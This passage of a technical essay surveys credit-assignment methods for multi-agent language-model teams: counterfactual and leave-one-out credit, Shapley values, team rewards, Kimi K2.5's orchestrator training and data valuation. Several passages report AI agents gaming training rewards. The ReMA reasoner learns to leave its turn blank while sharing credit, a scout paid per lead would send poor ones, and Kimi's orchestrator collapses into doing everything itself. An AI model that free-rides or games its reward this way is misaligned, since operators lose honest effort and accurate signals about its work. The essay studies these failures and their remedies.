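| 2 | 70 | 43.3 | +26.7 |
| 3 | 30 | 56.7 | −26.7 |
| 4 | 10 | 63.3 | −53.3 |

The later agents can respond differently to each report, and their responses count towards its credit. If report 4 leads C into a bad trade, the loss counts against report 4. Each report is compared only with the other three, because including it would shift the mean it is compared with. If all four were included, the mean would be 50 and the credits would shrink by a quarter, to 40, 20, −20 and −40.

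Chen and colleagues prove that these credits are correct on average if the trace records everything that affects the rest of the run, or if the rerun draws any random part afresh. The guarantee lapses if something relevant is hidden, such as a market that has moved since. They call the method exact, but only in the sense that the remaining error is sampling noise, which can still be large. If a message has n alternatives and a total of B continuations, the variance of each credit is

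σ² n² / (B (n − 1))

where σ² is the variance of the outcome between runs that start from the same alternative. If every run in the example scored either 0 or 100, σ² would average about 1,500. Four continuations per report would then give each credit a standard error of about 22, which is enough to tell report 1 from report 4 but not to rank reports 1 and 2 reliably.

#### Tests against a critic and in longer chains

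To check the rankings, Chen and colleagues used a team of two agents that solve mathematics problems, one planning and the other writing the solution. They used 16 fresh continuations of each alternative plan as a reference. C3's rankings from four continuations had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, close to the 0.73 correlation between two such references. A critic trained on C3's data reached only 0.29, and four times as much data did not close the gap. The critic was a small text model, so a much larger one might do better. The main reason to use a critic is that it can score a plan without new runs.

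They then measured reliability in longer workflows by splitting each alternative's continuations into two halves and checking how well the two rankings agreed. They did this only for the first message in each workflow:

| Workflow | Messages per run | Reliability | Variance of true values | Variance of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two agents | 2 | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| three agents | 3 | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
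| two agents, two turns each | 4 | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| five agents | 5 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| ten agents | 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

The noise roughly doubles between the shortest chain and the longest, while the differences worth measuring shrink by a factor of about 25. The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, and the other nine agents seem to do about as well with one restatement as with another, so a credit near zero may be correct. Under the paper's model of the noise, an operator who still wanted to rank the restatements as reliably as the plans in the two-agent team would need about 100 continuations of each restatement instead of two.

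C3 also improved training, though the size of the gain depended heavily on the limit on answer length. With answers limited to 512 tokens, the two-agent team scored 82.8% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 74.5% for a method that gives every message in a run the same score and 69.3% for one that uses a critic. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained team already scored 88.5%, and C3 raised this only to 89.5%. Much of the gain under the shorter limit may therefore have come from learning to finish within it. Under the longer limit, C3 used 120 million training tokens and the critic-based method used 192 million, because C3 regenerates only the messages after the one it is testing.

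### An agent's presence and its message

Like SHARP, *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses leave-one-out credit for training. In a chain of two agents, it estimates the first agent's contribution by rerunning the second without the first agent's message. This measures something different from C3, although it looks like a version of C3 that takes less compute.

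If the outcome averages 60 when C hears nothing from A, subtracting 60 from the outcomes of the same four reports gives credits of 30, 10, −30 and −50. The reports still rank in the same order, but their outcomes average 50, which is 10 lower than without a report, so each credit now includes a penalty of 10 whatever A writes. A report that led to an outcome of 55 would be better than A's average but would still get a credit of −5.

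Chen and colleagues prove that extra runs don't remove this offset, because it is a real difference between a team that hears from A and one that doesn't. When the fund trains A, the offset is harmless on average, for the same reason as COMA's baseline, although it can add noise. It distorts comparisons between agents, because each agent has a different offset. When the fund is deciding whether to keep A, the offset is the number it needs.

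In practice, the offset can be large for a single message and still average out across many. Chen and colleagues deleted the first agent's message in 150 runs of a three-agent team. In the 52 cases they examined closely, where the message strongly influenced the answer and the alternatives differed in value, deletion changed the success rate by an average of 0.20 in either direction, but by only 0.02 after gains and losses cancelled. Some of this spread must be sampling noise, though the downstream agents often managed without a plan and sometimes did better.

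Repairing a failed run usually requires replacing the faulty step. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes a method called CausalFlow that replaces a suspect step with a feasible alternative and checks whether the run then succeeds. Deleting the step would be a weaker test, because a run that fails with a faulty step may also fail without that step.

### Effects that pass through later agents

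C3 credits a message with everything that follows from it, including what other agents do in response, so if C misreads a sound report, the report's credit falls. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to separate these effects.

The main example is a simulated patient with sepsis. At each step an AI recommends a treatment, and a clinician can override it. In one run the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had a 0.82 probability of success. Some of this effect comes from the change in the patient's condition, and the rest comes from the different decisions the clinician and the AI would have made afterward.

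To separate the two, the method first gives both decision-makers the later actions they would have taken after the override, while the patient's condition still develops as if the override had not happened. This raises the probability of success from 0 to 0.374. Letting the override affect the patient too raises it to 0.82. So 45.6% of the effect runs through later decisions and 54.4% through the patient. The order of the steps matters because measuring the patient's part separately, with every later decision frozen, would generally give a different number, and the two parts would no longer add up to the whole.

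The method then uses Shapley values to divide the part of the effect that runs through later decisions among the agents. A coalition is a set of agents whose later actions can change while the others repeat what they did in the actual run. Adding the AI's separate effect to the clinician's would not work, because across 8,728 alternative actions in failed treatments, that sum differed from their joint effect by up to 95%.

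Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using this division to assign blame. A clinician should perhaps foresee how a patient will react to a treatment, but not how an unfamiliar AI will respond. On that view, the clinician in the example bears 73.5% of the blame for the choice at step 10, but not the 26.5% that ran through the AI's responses.

The method is less informative about agents that act only through others. In a second experiment, a language model gave instructions to two agents that collected and delivered objects. When the researchers forced one agent to pick up a different object, the language model sent it to a different destination. The language model got no credit for this, because only the other two agents could affect the environment directly. In the fund, C makes every trade, so C would get all the credit for any effect of A's report that runs through later agents. A checker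 between A and C would get none, even if it had rewritten the report. The results also rest on assumptions about how chance events would have turned out after a different action, which data from actual runs cannot fully test.

### Whether the credits have to add up

Leave-one-out credit gives the fund's agents a total of 120 for a profit of 100. Effective altruists, who try to find the ways of using money and time that do the most good, have long disagreed about whether this is a defect. Their projects often need several donors and organisations, so they have to decide how much of the result each can claim.

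Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that it is a defect for the credits to add up to more than the benefit. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of benefit, or each fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. The joint project needs both of them, so each can claim all 15 units, and their claims add up to 30. With separate projects, each can claim only 10, although the total benefit is 20. Donors who want the largest claim will therefore choose the worse option. The Shapley value credits each of them with 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so donors who maximise it will choose the better option.

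Double counting also misleads anyone who adds up reports. In another of Sempere's examples, saving a life requires all four parties to spend $5,000 each. Each can truthfully report saving a life for $5,000, but saving an additional life costs $20,000. Credit is undercounted when contributors are redundant. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so by this measure neither made a difference, and their credits add up to zero.

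*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), an essay defending Parfit's view, replies that there was never a reason to expect the credits to add up. If two of three judges vote for a debater, the debater and both judges are each necessary for the win. A decision-maker needs only the expected consequences of each option, including what other people will do. If Bob will pay for the joint project whatever happens, Alice can produce 15 by joining him or 10 by funding a separate project, so she should join. If Bob will fund a separate project, her money would achieve nothing in the joint one. The counterfactual rule gives Alice the right advice in both cases.

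Using the Shapley value can lead Alice to the wrong choice. If Bob has already paid and she compares 7.5 with 10, she will choose the separate project, which wastes Bob's money and reduces the total benefit from 15 to 10. Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that Bob's payment is now a fixed part of the situation and he is no longer a player. But that leaves Alice as the only player, and Sempere notes that with one player the Shapley value is the same as counterfactual credit.

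A problem remains when nobody's choice is fixed. If Alice and Bob each expect the other to choose the joint project, neither can do better by switching alone, and they end up with 15 when they could have had 20. Chappell gives the example of two surgeons who have to be on the same train to save anyone. They can save ten people if both take the first train and two if both take the second. If both take the second, each can truthfully say that choosing differently alone would have made things worse. Parfit recognized such cases, and his remedy was to consider sets of acts as well as single ones. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* goes further and calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" where people cooperate. That is too strong, because in the rescue cases everyone has the same aim and following the Shapley value still leads to bad choices.

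A reader commenting on the 2026 essay distinguishes dividing a fixed amount fairly from choosing an action, which resolves much of the dispute. Payments to the fund's suppliers have to add up to 100. Scaling leave-one-out credit down to 8.3, 8.3 and 83.3 would achieve that here, but scaling fails when every credit is zero, as with Newton and Leibniz. When the fund decides which agents to run, the credits don't have to add up to a fixed total. The fund controls the whole team, so it can forecast the effect of any change it is considering, including dropping both scouts at once.

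Agents that learn from their own difference rewards are in a position closer to Alice and Bob's. Wolpert and Tumer show that such a group settles where no agent can improve the joint outcome by changing only its own behaviour. The joint project is one such point, though not the best one. Rewarding the donors by Shapley value would lead each to leave the joint project for a credit of 10. But in the second rescue, the same rule would lead a rescuer with a credit of 25 to leave and save 50 people alone, and the other 100 would die.

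## Rewarding the team and learning each agent's value

The Shapley value and counterfactual credit both require estimating how a run would have gone if an agent had been missing or acted differently. A *team reward* avoids this by giving every agent the same score for the joint outcome. The operator runs the chain many times while the agents vary their actions. If the team tends to do better when an agent takes a certain action, training makes that action more likely.

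Suppose that the fund's synthesiser C is reliable and scout B finds the lead in half of its runs. When scout A finds the lead, the outcome is 100 if B finds it too and 90 if B doesn't, which averages 95. When A fails, the outcome is 90 if B finds the lead and 0 if B doesn't, which averages 45. Finding the lead therefore raises A's average reward by 50, although no single run shows this. If B improves and finds the lead 95% of the time, the difference falls to 14. The average depends on how often each situation arises, so coalitions that never occur don't affect it, which answers the main objection to the Shapley value.

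The best argument for a team reward is that it rewards every agent for the result the operator wants. A scout rewarded for each lead it sends may learn to send many poor ones, but with a team reward, sending them raises its reward only if the fund makes more money. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that separate rewards for each role need careful design and can conflict, whereas a joint reward lets agents specialise as the task requires.

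There is also a mathematical argument. The average update to agent i's parameters is proportional to

average of [ (team outcome − baseline) × ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ) ]

where πᵢ(aᵢ) is the probability that agent i would take the action it took, and ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ) is the change in parameters that would make that action more likely. This average is the slope of the expected team outcome with respect to agent i's own parameters. The difference reward produces the same average update, and the two rewards differ only in how much noise surrounds it.

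But the noise can be severe. Suppose again that each agent adds an independent amount to the score with a standard deviation of 10, and the operator wants to measure the difference between two of one agent's actions with a standard error of 2. This takes 50 runs of each action with a single agent but 5,000 with 100 agents, because the score also includes the random variation from the other 99. All the agents can learn from the same runs, but older runs become less informative as the agents change.

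The studies described earlier differ on how much individual credit matters. In SHARP, it did only slightly better than a team reward, but in the advertising study, training with a team reward left the model worse than it was before training.

### Learning a division from many runs

Between a single team reward and a full table of coalitions lies a third option, which is to learn from past runs how the team's result depends on each agent. Peter Sunehag and colleagues proposed the simplest version, value-decomposition networks (VDN), in 2017. VDN predicts the team outcome as a sum:

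Q_team = Q₁(o₁, a₁) + Q₂(o₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(oₙ, aₙ)

Each Qᵢ is a neural network that receives only what agent i observes (oᵢ) and does (aᵢ). Training adjusts all the networks together until the sum of their values matches the team's results, without anyone specifying what the individual values should be. The agents can then maximize the sum by each picking the action with the highest value in its own network.

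A sum can't represent the value of the fund's two scouts. One successful scout is worth 90, so a sum would make two worth 180, but together they are worth only 100. If all four combinations of success and failure are equally common, the best-fitting sum predicts 20 when neither scout finds the lead, 70 when one does and 120 when both do. These predictions are wrong, but they are still higher when more scouts find the lead.

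QMIX, which Tabish Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the sum with a learned function f:

Q_team = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s), with ∂Q_team/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent

The function can depend on the overall state s, and it can be nonlinear, so a second scout can add less than the first. The only restriction is that raising one agent's value must never lower the team's. As with VDN, each agent can therefore choose its own action independently.

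This restriction rules out cases in which an agent's best action depends on what another agent does at the same time. Suppose that each scout chooses between a hard lead, which needs both of them, and an easy one, which also needs both but is worth less:

| | B takes the hard lead | B takes the easy lead |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the hard lead | 100 | 0 |
| A takes the easy lead | 0 | 60 |

A should choose the same lead as B, but QMIX has to rank A's two actions in the same order whatever B does. If each scout independently tries the hard lead in one run out of ten, the best fit under this restriction predicts 60 when both take the easy lead and about 5 for every other combination. Both scouts would then settle on the easy lead and miss the outcome of 100 from both taking the hard lead.

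The learned values are also unsuitable for dividing a payment. In VDN, adding 5 to all of A's values and subtracting 5 from all of B's leaves every predicted total unchanged, so the data can show which of A's actions is better but not how much of the total belongs to A.

A *centralised critic* makes no attempt to divide the outcome. It predicts the team's result from information about the whole team, and this prediction serves as the baseline in training. The best-known method of this kind is MAPPO, which Chao Yu and colleagues published in 2021. In simplified form,

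advantage at time t = team reward from t onwards − V(sₜ)

where V(sₜ) is the critic's prediction. If the critic expects 80 on an easy day and the fund earns 90, the advantage is 10. If it expects 20 on a hard day and the fund earns 60, the advantage is 40. The critic removes noise that comes from the difficulty of the day. But if all agents use the same prediction, they also get the same advantage, so a good report from A and a bad decision by C at the same step are still mixed together. COMA's critic goes further by comparing one agent's alternative actions.

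Researchers developed these methods largely on games, especially small battles in StarCraft. MAPPO surprised many of them by achieving competitive results, because it was a fairly standard single-agent method with a central critic. As with COMA, results from such games are weak evidence about language models.

### Carrying team rewards over to language models

Liu and colleagues avoid both mixing functions and central critics, which they argue scale poorly when every observation and action is a long text. Their method, MAGRPO, adapts GRPO, a popular way of training a single language model that compares several attempts at the same task. In MAGRPO the whole team makes G attempts, and the advantage of attempt g is

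Â(g) = R(g) − [R(1) + … + R(G)] / G

where R is the joint reward. If four attempts by the fund earn 100, 90, 0 and 90, the average is 70 and the advantages are +30, +20, −70 and +20. A, B and C all train on these same four numbers.

The main test used two models with 3 billion parameters each, one writing a helper function and the other writing the main program, without seeing each other's work. On problems chosen because they could be split, the pair passed 40.1% of tests before training and 71.2% afterwards. A single model with 7 billion parameters passed 63.4%, or 66.7% after its own training. On a standard set of problems, many of which are hard to split, the trained pair passed 61.6% and the untrained single model passed 64.8%. The reward also included a bonus for using the helper function, so it encouraged cooperation directly.

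Liu and colleagues also trained two models to summarise posts at different lengths, and their score rose from 23.2 to 94.5 out of 100. But the score measured relative length, shared vocabulary and the use of transition words. A team reward can only train what it measures, and joint work is often hard to measure well. One alternative is to learn the reward from comparisons of different results, made by people or models. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this performed nearly as well as training with well-defined rewards, although the results depended on the data and on which model made the comparisons.

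All of these coding and summarising teams had two agents, so they hardly test the problem of noise in large teams. *LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) varied the team's size in a game where pistons work together to move a ball. Its method uses a language model as the central critic, which reads the whole run and describes in words how each agent helped or hurt. Other model calls turn those descriptions into new instructions for the agents. The method's score fell from 37.2 with 10 agents to 22.9 with 20, and all seven competing methods also did worse with 20. This fits the argument about noise, but the scores may have fallen simply because 20 pistons are harder to coordinate.

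GRPO's comparisons make sense when every attempt starts from the same prompt, but in longer conversations the prompts can differ. *Stronger-MAS* points out that prompts in a team vary by role and turn, and *MAS-OPD* (2026) adds that attempts diverge as agents respond to one another. If A sends C a good report in one attempt and a bad one in the next, comparing C's two decisions partly credits C for A's work.

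Researchers have not settled on a remedy. Zhang's survey of orchestration traces describes Dr. MAS, which stabilises training by normalising each agent's advantages separately. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* returns to critics, arguing that averages over complete runs are too noisy and need too many samples. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) also uses a critic while keeping a single joint reward. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) still prefers MAGRPO's approach because it considers central critics computationally demanding and unstable with language models.

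### How an agent learns to do nothing

A team reward also goes to an agent that contributes nothing, as long as the others make up for it. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in ReMA, a system for solving mathematics problems. A planner and a reasoner take turns, and every turn gets the same credit for the final answer. The planner is supposed to set goals and check progress while the reasoner does the calculations. After training, the reasoner often left its turn blank or repeated what the planner had written.

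To measure this, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one agent's message and checked how much its predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but during training the reasoner's influence fell almost to zero and the planner's grew. The team's score on the MATH500 benchmark fell slightly, from 75.0% to 74.4%. Telling the agents to avoid trivial responses raised it only to 75.6%.

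The paper traces much of the problem to one term in the training objective. The objective divides each run's contribution by its number of turns, T, so that long runs don't dominate training:

contribution of turn t = Zₜ / T

where Zₜ is the update that turn t would otherwise cause. Suppose two runs share the same opening and both succeed, one in two turns and the other in six. The next message gets a weight of 1/2 in the short run and 1/6 in the long one. Unless the long run's Zₜ is at least three times as large, training reinforces the message that led to the short run more strongly. Early in training, runs with a lazy agent consistently had fewer turns, so the term favoured them.

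This explanation works for successful runs. When both runs fail, Zhang and colleagues' formula implies a larger penalty for the shorter one, because it divides the penalty by a smaller T, although they say that the term penalises the shorter run less and so favours short runs here too. The net effect must therefore depend on how often short and long runs succeed.

The remedy, Dr. MAMR, has three parts. It removes the division by T. It credits each message for its influence, which is how much deleting the message changes the probability of the next one, averaged over similar messages in other runs. It also lets the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again, with a reward if doing so makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. The paper describes the influence measure as inspired by the Shapley value, but the measure averages over similar messages, not coalitions.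 Influence also differs from usefulness, because a misleading message can strongly affect the next one.

| Average score on seven benchmarks | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| ReMA | 51.97 | 57.24 |
| One agent, trained with GRPO | 55.08 | 58.05 |
| Dr. MAMR | 58.43 | 62.49 |

Without the remedy, the two-agent team did worse than one agent. With it, the team did better on average, although the single 14-billion-parameter agent stayed slightly ahead on two of the seven benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks are small. AIME24, for example, has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points.

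Tests that removed one component at a time suggest that the division by T was only part of the cause. On OlympiadBench, a larger set of problems, the full method scored 52.34 with the 7-billion-parameter model. Restoring the division lowered the score to 47.85, and removing the influence measure lowered it to 45.31. Even with the objective corrected, both agents receive the same reward, whatever each one does.

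### Roles, messages and the decision to create an agent

In a survey of orchestration traces, Zhang identifies three units in a chain that could receive credit but have no close counterpart in earlier research: the role, the message and the orchestrator's decision.

Assigning credit to roles is useful when individual agents don't last. An orchestrator may create a checker for one task and never use that agent again, but it will create other checkers. One model may also play several roles. The survey describes MATPO, in which a planner and a worker share parameters but receive separate advantages. Without that separation, training could not distinguish a good plan followed by poor work from a poor plan followed by good work.

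Crediting messages individually matters because their effects vary widely. A single warning that a plan won't work can turn a 1,500-step run from failure into success, yet equal credit gives it the same weight as routine chatter. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection in May 2026, only two assigned a signal to individual messages, and only C3 estimated what would have happened with a different message.

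The orchestrator's decision to create an agent is even harder to credit, because the alternative is a run without that agent or anything it did. Records of past runs can be misleading. Suppose an orchestrator succeeds on 90% of easy tasks without a checker. On hard tasks it succeeds 30% of the time without one and 50% with one, so it creates a checker only for hard tasks. The records will show a success rate of 50% with a checker and 90% without. The checker seems to lower the success rate, although it adds 20 percentage points on the hard tasks where the orchestrator uses it.

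Zhang argues that, without further assumptions, the effect can't be worked out from such records unless the orchestrator sometimes makes each choice in the same situation. Training can provide some of these comparisons, because repeated attempts at a task start from the same point and an orchestrator that is still exploring will sometimes create an agent and sometimes not. Later in a run, the same situation rarely occurs twice. An operator could restore the trace and try both options, as C3 does for messages, but Zhang found no method that did this for creating agents. The survey also found no method that trained an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

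Combining credit for several units can also count the same success twice, for example if one method rewards a checker's warning and another rewards the orchestrator for the decision that led to it. When one model plays both roles, this success could have too much influence on its training. Zhang found no method that divides the reward between the levels to prevent this.

### Kimi's agent swarm

Kimi K2.5 is the clearest public example of training an orchestrator at large scale. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) explains that the team avoided most of the credit problem by training only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the training procedure treats their reports like results from any other tool. The team chose this approach because the correctness of the final answer doesn't show which sub-agents worked well.

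Training only the orchestrator gives it the whole outcome as its reward, including the effects of its sub-agents' mistakes. Over many runs it can learn to write clearer instructions or divide the work differently. But the sub-agents don't learn, so a weakness that better instructions can't overcome will remain.

The outcome alone was not enough to teach the orchestrator to use a team. It tended to do everything itself, which the report calls serial collapse. Kimi Team therefore added two terms to the reward:

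reward = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf measures success at the task and r_parallel rewards creating sub-agents. By itself, r_parallel would encourage the orchestrator to create many agents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards subtasks that the agents complete. Both r_parallel and r_finish reward activity that may not improve the result, so their weights, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, leaving only r_perf.

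Training also limits the length of the slowest path through the work, which the report measures in "critical steps":

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

If the orchestrator takes one step and then starts three sub-agents that need 10, 10 and 40 steps, the stage takes 41 critical steps. Dividing the same work into three parts of 20 steps reduces that to 21. Adding a fourth agent doesn't help unless it shortens the longest part.

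On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the swarm scored 78.4% and a single K2.5 agent 60.6%. Much of that gap came from the limit on how much text one agent can keep in context, since a single agent that managed its context better scored 74.9%. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, the swarm scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7%, and the swarm reached a given accuracy 3 to 4.5 times faster. These comparisons measure the whole system and don't isolate the effect of the reward terms or of keeping the sub-agents fixed. Zhang notes that the public material lacks the detail needed to reproduce the training.

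Later tests suggest that K2.5 learned to create parallel work more readily than to organise it well. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared several models as orchestrators and found that K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer but gained at least as much speed from working in parallel.

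## Valuing an agent's output as data

In Kimi K2.5's training, the orchestrator receives a sub-agent's report as an input, like the result from any other tool. Researchers in data valuation estimate how much each example in a training set contributed to the resulting model, for instance so that a company can pay the people who supplied the data. If a report is like a training example, their methods may also work for valuing reports.

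Valuing agents' reports has a lot in common with valuing training data. Training combines many examples into one model, a synthesiser combines many reports into one answer, and somebody then scores the result. In both cases some inputs repeat others and some are wrong, and nobody needs to know how the inputs came about to value them. Testing a report also takes much less computation. The fund only has to call C once more to find out what it would have decided without A's report, whereas someone has to retrain a model to find out how it would have done without an example.

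In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025) study a case between the two. A platform retrieves documents, a language model summarises them, and the platform wants to share its revenue with the documents' authors. Each document's credit is its Shapley value, with the quality of the summary as the outcome. The test used Amazon reviews, with two questions about each of 24 products and eight reviews per question. Exact values require a summary of every non-empty subset of the eight reviews, or 255 summaries per question. A shortcut, Cluster Shapley, groups similar reviews, treats each group as one player and divides the group's value equally among its reviews. With four groups, this takes only 15 summaries per question.

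Equal division differed from the exact Shapley values by more than 150% on average, and division by relevance to the question differed by more than 30%. These differences are a reason to reject the simpler rules only if one accepts the Shapley value as the standard.

Applied to the fund, this approach treats C as a fixed process, like the summariser, and gives credit only to the scouts. They are interchangeable, so each gets 50, compared with 18.3 when C was also a player. Data valuation can compare the reports that a synthesiser reads, but it can't divide the credit between the reports and the synthesiser.

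### Changing an input's weight slightly

An influence function estimates how a result would change if one input counted slightly more. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted this idea from statistics to machine learning. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss, a measure of error, over n examples. If one example z gets a little extra weight, the best parameters shift slightly, and so does the loss on a test case. The rate of change is

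influence of z on the test loss = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L(z) and ∇L(test) describe how the loss on each case changes with the parameters. H is a matrix of second derivatives, which reflects how strongly the training set as a whole holds the parameters in place. If the influence is negative, giving z more weight would reduce the test error. Removing z changes its weight by −1/n, so multiplying the influence by −1/n gives an estimate of the effect of removal without any retraining.

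Koh and Liang checked this on a simple classifier trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They took the 500 examples with the largest estimated effects on one test image and retrained the model repeatedly, leaving out one example at a time. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. The theory assumes that the loss is smooth and has a single minimum, and that training has reached it. Large neural networks don't meet these conditions, although the estimates were still informative for a small network.

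#### Three forecasts

Suppose that a synthesiser averages the forecasts of three agents, who give an event probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the event occurs. The average is 0.6 and the squared error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Without the first forecast, the average would be 0.45 and the squared error 0.3025. The first forecast's leave-one-out credit is the increase in error when it is removed, 0.3025 − 0.16 = 0.1425.

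To find the gradient, start with a weight of 1 on each forecast and divide the weighted sum by the total weight. A small increase in the weight on forecast f then reduces the squared error at a rate of

2 × (1 − m) × (f − m) / 3

where m is the average. For the first forecast this is 2 × 0.4 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.08.

| Forecast | Leave-one-out credit | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1425 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.053 |
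| 0.1 | −0.1375 | −0.133 |

With a plain average and squared error, the two measures always rank forecasts of a yes-or-no event the same way, because both depend on how far a forecast pulls the average towards the truth. They could disagree only if removing a forecast pushed the average past the truth, which is impossible because the truth is either 0 or 1 and an average of probabilities can't fall outside that range.

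Gradients and leave-one-out credit can disagree when the agents forecast a quantity. Suppose the true value is 100 and the forecasts are 80, 99 and 118, which average 99. Putting slightly less weight on the forecast of 80 would bring the average closer to 100, so its gradient is negative (−12.7) and it ranks last. But the forecast of 80 also balances the forecast of 118, and removing it would raise the average to 108.5. Its leave-one-out credit is therefore 71.25, which ranks it second, ahead of the forecast of 99, which gets 0.

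The two measures also disagree when a decision depends on a cutoff. If C trades only when the average probability is above 0.55, removing either the 0.9 or the 0.8 cancels the trade, but every gradient is zero because a tiny change in weight can't move the average from 0.6 to below 0.55.

Even when the rankings agree, the sizes can differ a lot. The first forecast's gradient is only 56% of its leave-one-out credit, because removing one forecast out of three is a large change. With 300 forecasts, 100 at each value, the gap for a forecast of 0.9 would be less than half a percent. Influence functions are therefore better suited to training sets with thousands of examples than to chains with a few agents. They also need adjustable weights on the inputs. The hedge fund Numerai can use a gradient-based score because it takes a weighted combination of predictions from many outside models, but a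 language model that reads three reports has no such weights.

### Data Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied the Shapley value to training data, treating each example as a player. The outcome for a coalition of examples is the performance of a model trained on them alone. An example's value therefore depends on the rest of the data, the learning algorithm and the performance measure. Similarly, a scout's report may be worth a lot to one synthesiser and nothing to another.

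For the three forecasts, Data Shapley also needs an outcome for the empty coalition. If the synthesiser outputs 0.5 when it has no forecasts, the credits are 0.224, 0.183 and −0.316. The ranking is the same as before, and the credits add up to 0.09, the amount by which the three forecasts together reduced the error.

Evaluating each coalition requires training another model, so Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders of the training examples and stop early in each one. Once performance is within a small tolerance of what the full dataset achieves, they assign the remaining examples zero credit for that order. This works because later examples usually add less and less to performance.

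In Ghorbani and Zou's tests, inspecting the examples with the lowest credit first was the quickest way to find mislabelled data on all three datasets. Leave-one-out credit worked reasonably well on one dataset but was little better than random inspection on the other two. But a low value doesn't always mean the data is bad. In a test with medical records from 22 health centres, the data from Nottingham had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor in the full population, but in the Nottingham data, patients who developed the disease were not significantly older than those who didn't. They suspect that this difference explains the negative value. A scout that covers an unusual market could get negative credit for a similar reason.

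*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, without assumptions about how outcomes depend on the data, using such values to choose data can be no better than choosing at random.

### Values from a single training run

Another limitation of retraining is that it measures an example's average contribution to the models a training procedure might produce, while an operator often wants to know its contribution to the model actually produced. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) computes values for that model while it trains. Training consists of many small steps, each using a batch of examples. The method calculates each example's Shapley value within a step and adds up the results over the whole run.

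Because each step changes the model only slightly, the calculation needs no enumeration of coalitions. In its simplest form,

credit of z at one step ≈ η × ∇ℓ(validation) · ∇ℓ(z)

where η is the size of the step and ∇ℓ is again the change in loss with the parameters. The credit is positive if learning from z also reduces the error on separate validation data. A more accurate version adds a term for interactions within the batch, which lowers the credit of examples that have near copies there. The simple version took about as long as ordinary training, and the more accurate one about twice as long.

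Wang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a small language model, and the Pile, a public collection of text that its creators had already filtered. About 16% of the texts had negative values. When the researchers removed these and retrained the model, it reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. They also ranked about 320,000 training texts by their estimated contribution to a new story. One text shared the story's topic but almost none of its wording. It ranked around 142nd by the more accurate version, 292nd by influence function and 20,917th by word overlap. If synthesisers reword what they read in the same way, counting shared phrases will miss much of what a report contributed.

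The method needs the validation data before training starts, and its formulas are for a basic training algorithm and don't apply directly to Adam, a more popular one. It also measures only each example's immediate effect, ignoring how the run would have continued without it. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) estimates the longer effect of removing an example from the step that used it and then continuing training. Two identical examples can get different scores depending on when they appear, whereas an influence function scores them the same. In a 410-million-parameter model, examples near the start and end of training had more influence than those in the middle.

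The forecasts show how the two methods differ. Suppose the synthesiser starts with an estimate of 0.5 and reads the forecasts one at a time, moving halfway towards each. Its estimate goes to 0.7, then 0.75, then 0.425.

| Forecast, in order | Immediate reduction in error | Reduction after later steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.0275 | 0.029 |
| 0.1 | −0.268 | −0.268 |

The first forecast's credit shrinks from 0.16 to 0.06 because later forecasts partly overwrite it. Reversing the order changes the immediate credit to 0.2875 for the 0.8 forecast and 0.127 for the 0.9 forecast, so the better forecast now ranks second. An operator could copy either method by asking C for a provisional answer after each report, but committing to an answer early might change a language model's final answer.

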